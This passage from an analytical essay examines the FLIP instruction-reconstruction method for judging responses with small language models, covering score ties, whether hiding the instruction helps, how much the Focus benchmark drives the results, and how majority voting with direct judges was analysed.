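A simpler explanation is that FLIP's scores rarely tie, whereas a pointwise judge has only ten possible ratings. Song and colleagues found that 10 was the most common rating for every model they checked.

They also tested a finer direct score, the probability that a model gives to the word "Correct". For the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, filtering by this probability raised accuracy by 3.39 points, compared with 0.64 for written scores from 1 to 10. This is an exception to their general finding that such small models gain nothing. The probability and written scores raised accuracy by 5.27 and 2.78 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and by 2.38 and 2.08 for the 72-billion one. The finer score helped the small models most, a pattern that Wang and colleagues also found and attribute to the validation-generation gap.

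However, the two methods differ in more than how fine their scores are. Only the written scores came with an explanation, and the two methods used different cut-offs. The probability method was also less reliable across models, and it brought no gain for some models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

Fewer ties can't explain FLIP's lead on Focus, because listwise judging never ties and FLIP still beat it easily there among readable results. The image-generation experiments support this, since the probability of "yes" is a fine-grained score but made a worse reward than the likelihood of the prompt. Outside Focus, FLIP barely led listwise judging among readable results, so there may be little difference to explain.

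Two experiments would show how much the finer scores matter. One is to average several direct ratings from each of the 13 small models, or compute the weighted average from the model's probabilities, and compare the result with FLIP on the same items. If direct scoring then matched FLIP, a gap between generating and judging would not be needed to explain the results. The other is to round FLIP's existing scores to the nearest tenth, which requires no new model outputs. In the atomic-bomb example, the printed scores of 0.341 and 0.318 would both become 0.3, turning a correct ranking into a tie.

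### Does hiding the instruction help?

FLIP may also benefit from the fact that its model never sees the instruction. A direct judge does see it, which can affect how it reads the response. After seeing a request for reasons for and against using the atomic bomb, it might treat an essay on public opinion as an answer, because the essay mentions some of those reasons. A model that sees only the essay has no request to influence its reading. Wang and colleagues note that off-topic responses easily mislead LLM judges. If so, FLIP's advantage comes from hiding the instruction, and generating text is just one way to use a response on its own.

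The similarity experiment gives some evidence against this. When the Qwen3 models rated the similarity themselves, they still guessed the instruction without seeing it, but their accuracy was only 21.0%, compared with the 25.6% the same four models averaged with ordinary pointwise rating. Hiding the instruction while the model read the response wasn't enough to improve accuracy. This evidence is weak because ties counted as errors in both cases, and similarity ratings may tie even more often than quality ratings.

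A multiple-choice test could separate the effect of hiding the instruction from the effect of generating one. The model would see a response and four possible instructions in random order, and pick the one that the response answers. On Focus, the options could be the real request and the altered ones that Malik and colleagues used to produce the wrong responses. The model wouldn't know which request was real, so that request couldn't bias its reading, and it wouldn't have to generate an instruction. If small models did as well on this test as FLIP does, FLIP's advantage would not depend on generation. If they did badly, Wang and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger.

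### How much is due to the benchmark?

Much of FLIP's average lead comes from Focus, where wrong responses are especially easy to detect by reconstructing the instruction. The lead could therefore reflect that one skill rather than a general weakness in judging that FLIP avoids. FLIP's success on these responses doesn't explain why small judges find them so hard to reject.

In the best-of-16 experiments, FLIP also beat the direct judges on ordinary samples from one model, which suggests that the benchmark does not fully explain FLIP's advantage. However, unreadable outputs may have hurt the judges in these experiments too.

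A better test would give each instruction in one set a good response and several flawed versions of it. One version would drift off-topic, another would contain a false date, and another would break a rule or include a calculation error. The same writer would produce all the responses, at similar lengths. If small models are bad at judging in general and reconstruction avoids the problem, FLIP should lead on every kind of flaw. If the lead comes from how Malik and colleagues built Focus, it should appear only for off-topic versions. The RewardBench 2 subsets already suggest the second explanation, but they differ in instructions and writers as well as errors.

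### Combining FLIP with direct judges

Wang and colleagues support their explanation with one more result. For each of the 13 small models, they combined pointwise, listwise and pairwise judging with FLIP by majority vote. The vote was right 20.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.5% for FLIP alone. They conclude that the gap makes small models' judgments unreliable, so voting adds noise instead of complementary information.

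But FLIP has only one vote out of four, so the three direct methods can outvote it even when they are inaccurate. Suppose each direct method picks one of the four responses at random. The response with the most votes wins, and a tie counts as an error. When FLIP picks the correct response, that response wins with probability 28/64, or 43.75%, because it needs at least one more vote. When FLIP is wrong, the correct response wins with probability 7/64, or 10.9%. The last column of the table applies these figures to FLIP's accuracy on each subset.

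| Subset | FLIP alone | Actual vote | Expected vote if the judges guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 59.6% | 32.5% | 30.5% |
| Factuality | 27.9% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| Precise IF | 23.3% | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Math | 27.2% | 17.2% | 19.9% |
| Average | 34.5% | 20.4% | 22.3% |

The actual results are close to what three judges would produce by guessing. They confirm that the direct methods' votes were unreliable under these rules, which their individual scores had already shown. They don't show whether the cause was a validation-generation gap, coarse ratings or unreadable outputs, since any of these would make a vote unreliable.

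Equal votes are also a bad way to combine scorers of unequal quality. If voters make independent errors and spread them evenly over the wrong responses, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is log(3p/(1−p)), which is zero for a voter who guesses among four responses. Based on the accuracies on readable Focus results, the weights are 1.56 for FLIP, 0.73 for listwise judging, 0.50 for pairwise judging and 0.08 for pointwise rating. The three judges' weights total 1.31, so FLIP should win even when all three agree on a different response. In an equal vote, any two judges who agree on a different response can stop FLIP's choice from winning.

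Song and colleagues found that different judgments from one small model can complement each other. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, accuracy rose by 5.27 points when they filtered answers by the probability of "Correct", by 2.78 when they filtered by written scores, and by 7.68 when they kept only the answers that passed both filters. The same combination didn't help the 0.5-billion-parameter model, so the extra judgments may add nothing below a certain model size.

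Wang and colleagues suggest that an adaptive combination might work better than a uniform vote. FLIP would catch off-topic responses, and LLM judges would handle cases such as refusals. A simple version would use FLIP to discard responses that seem to answer a different request, then have a direct judge choose among the rest. If this beat FLIP alone on factual and mathematical errors, the small judges' ratings would contain useful information that the majority vote obscured.
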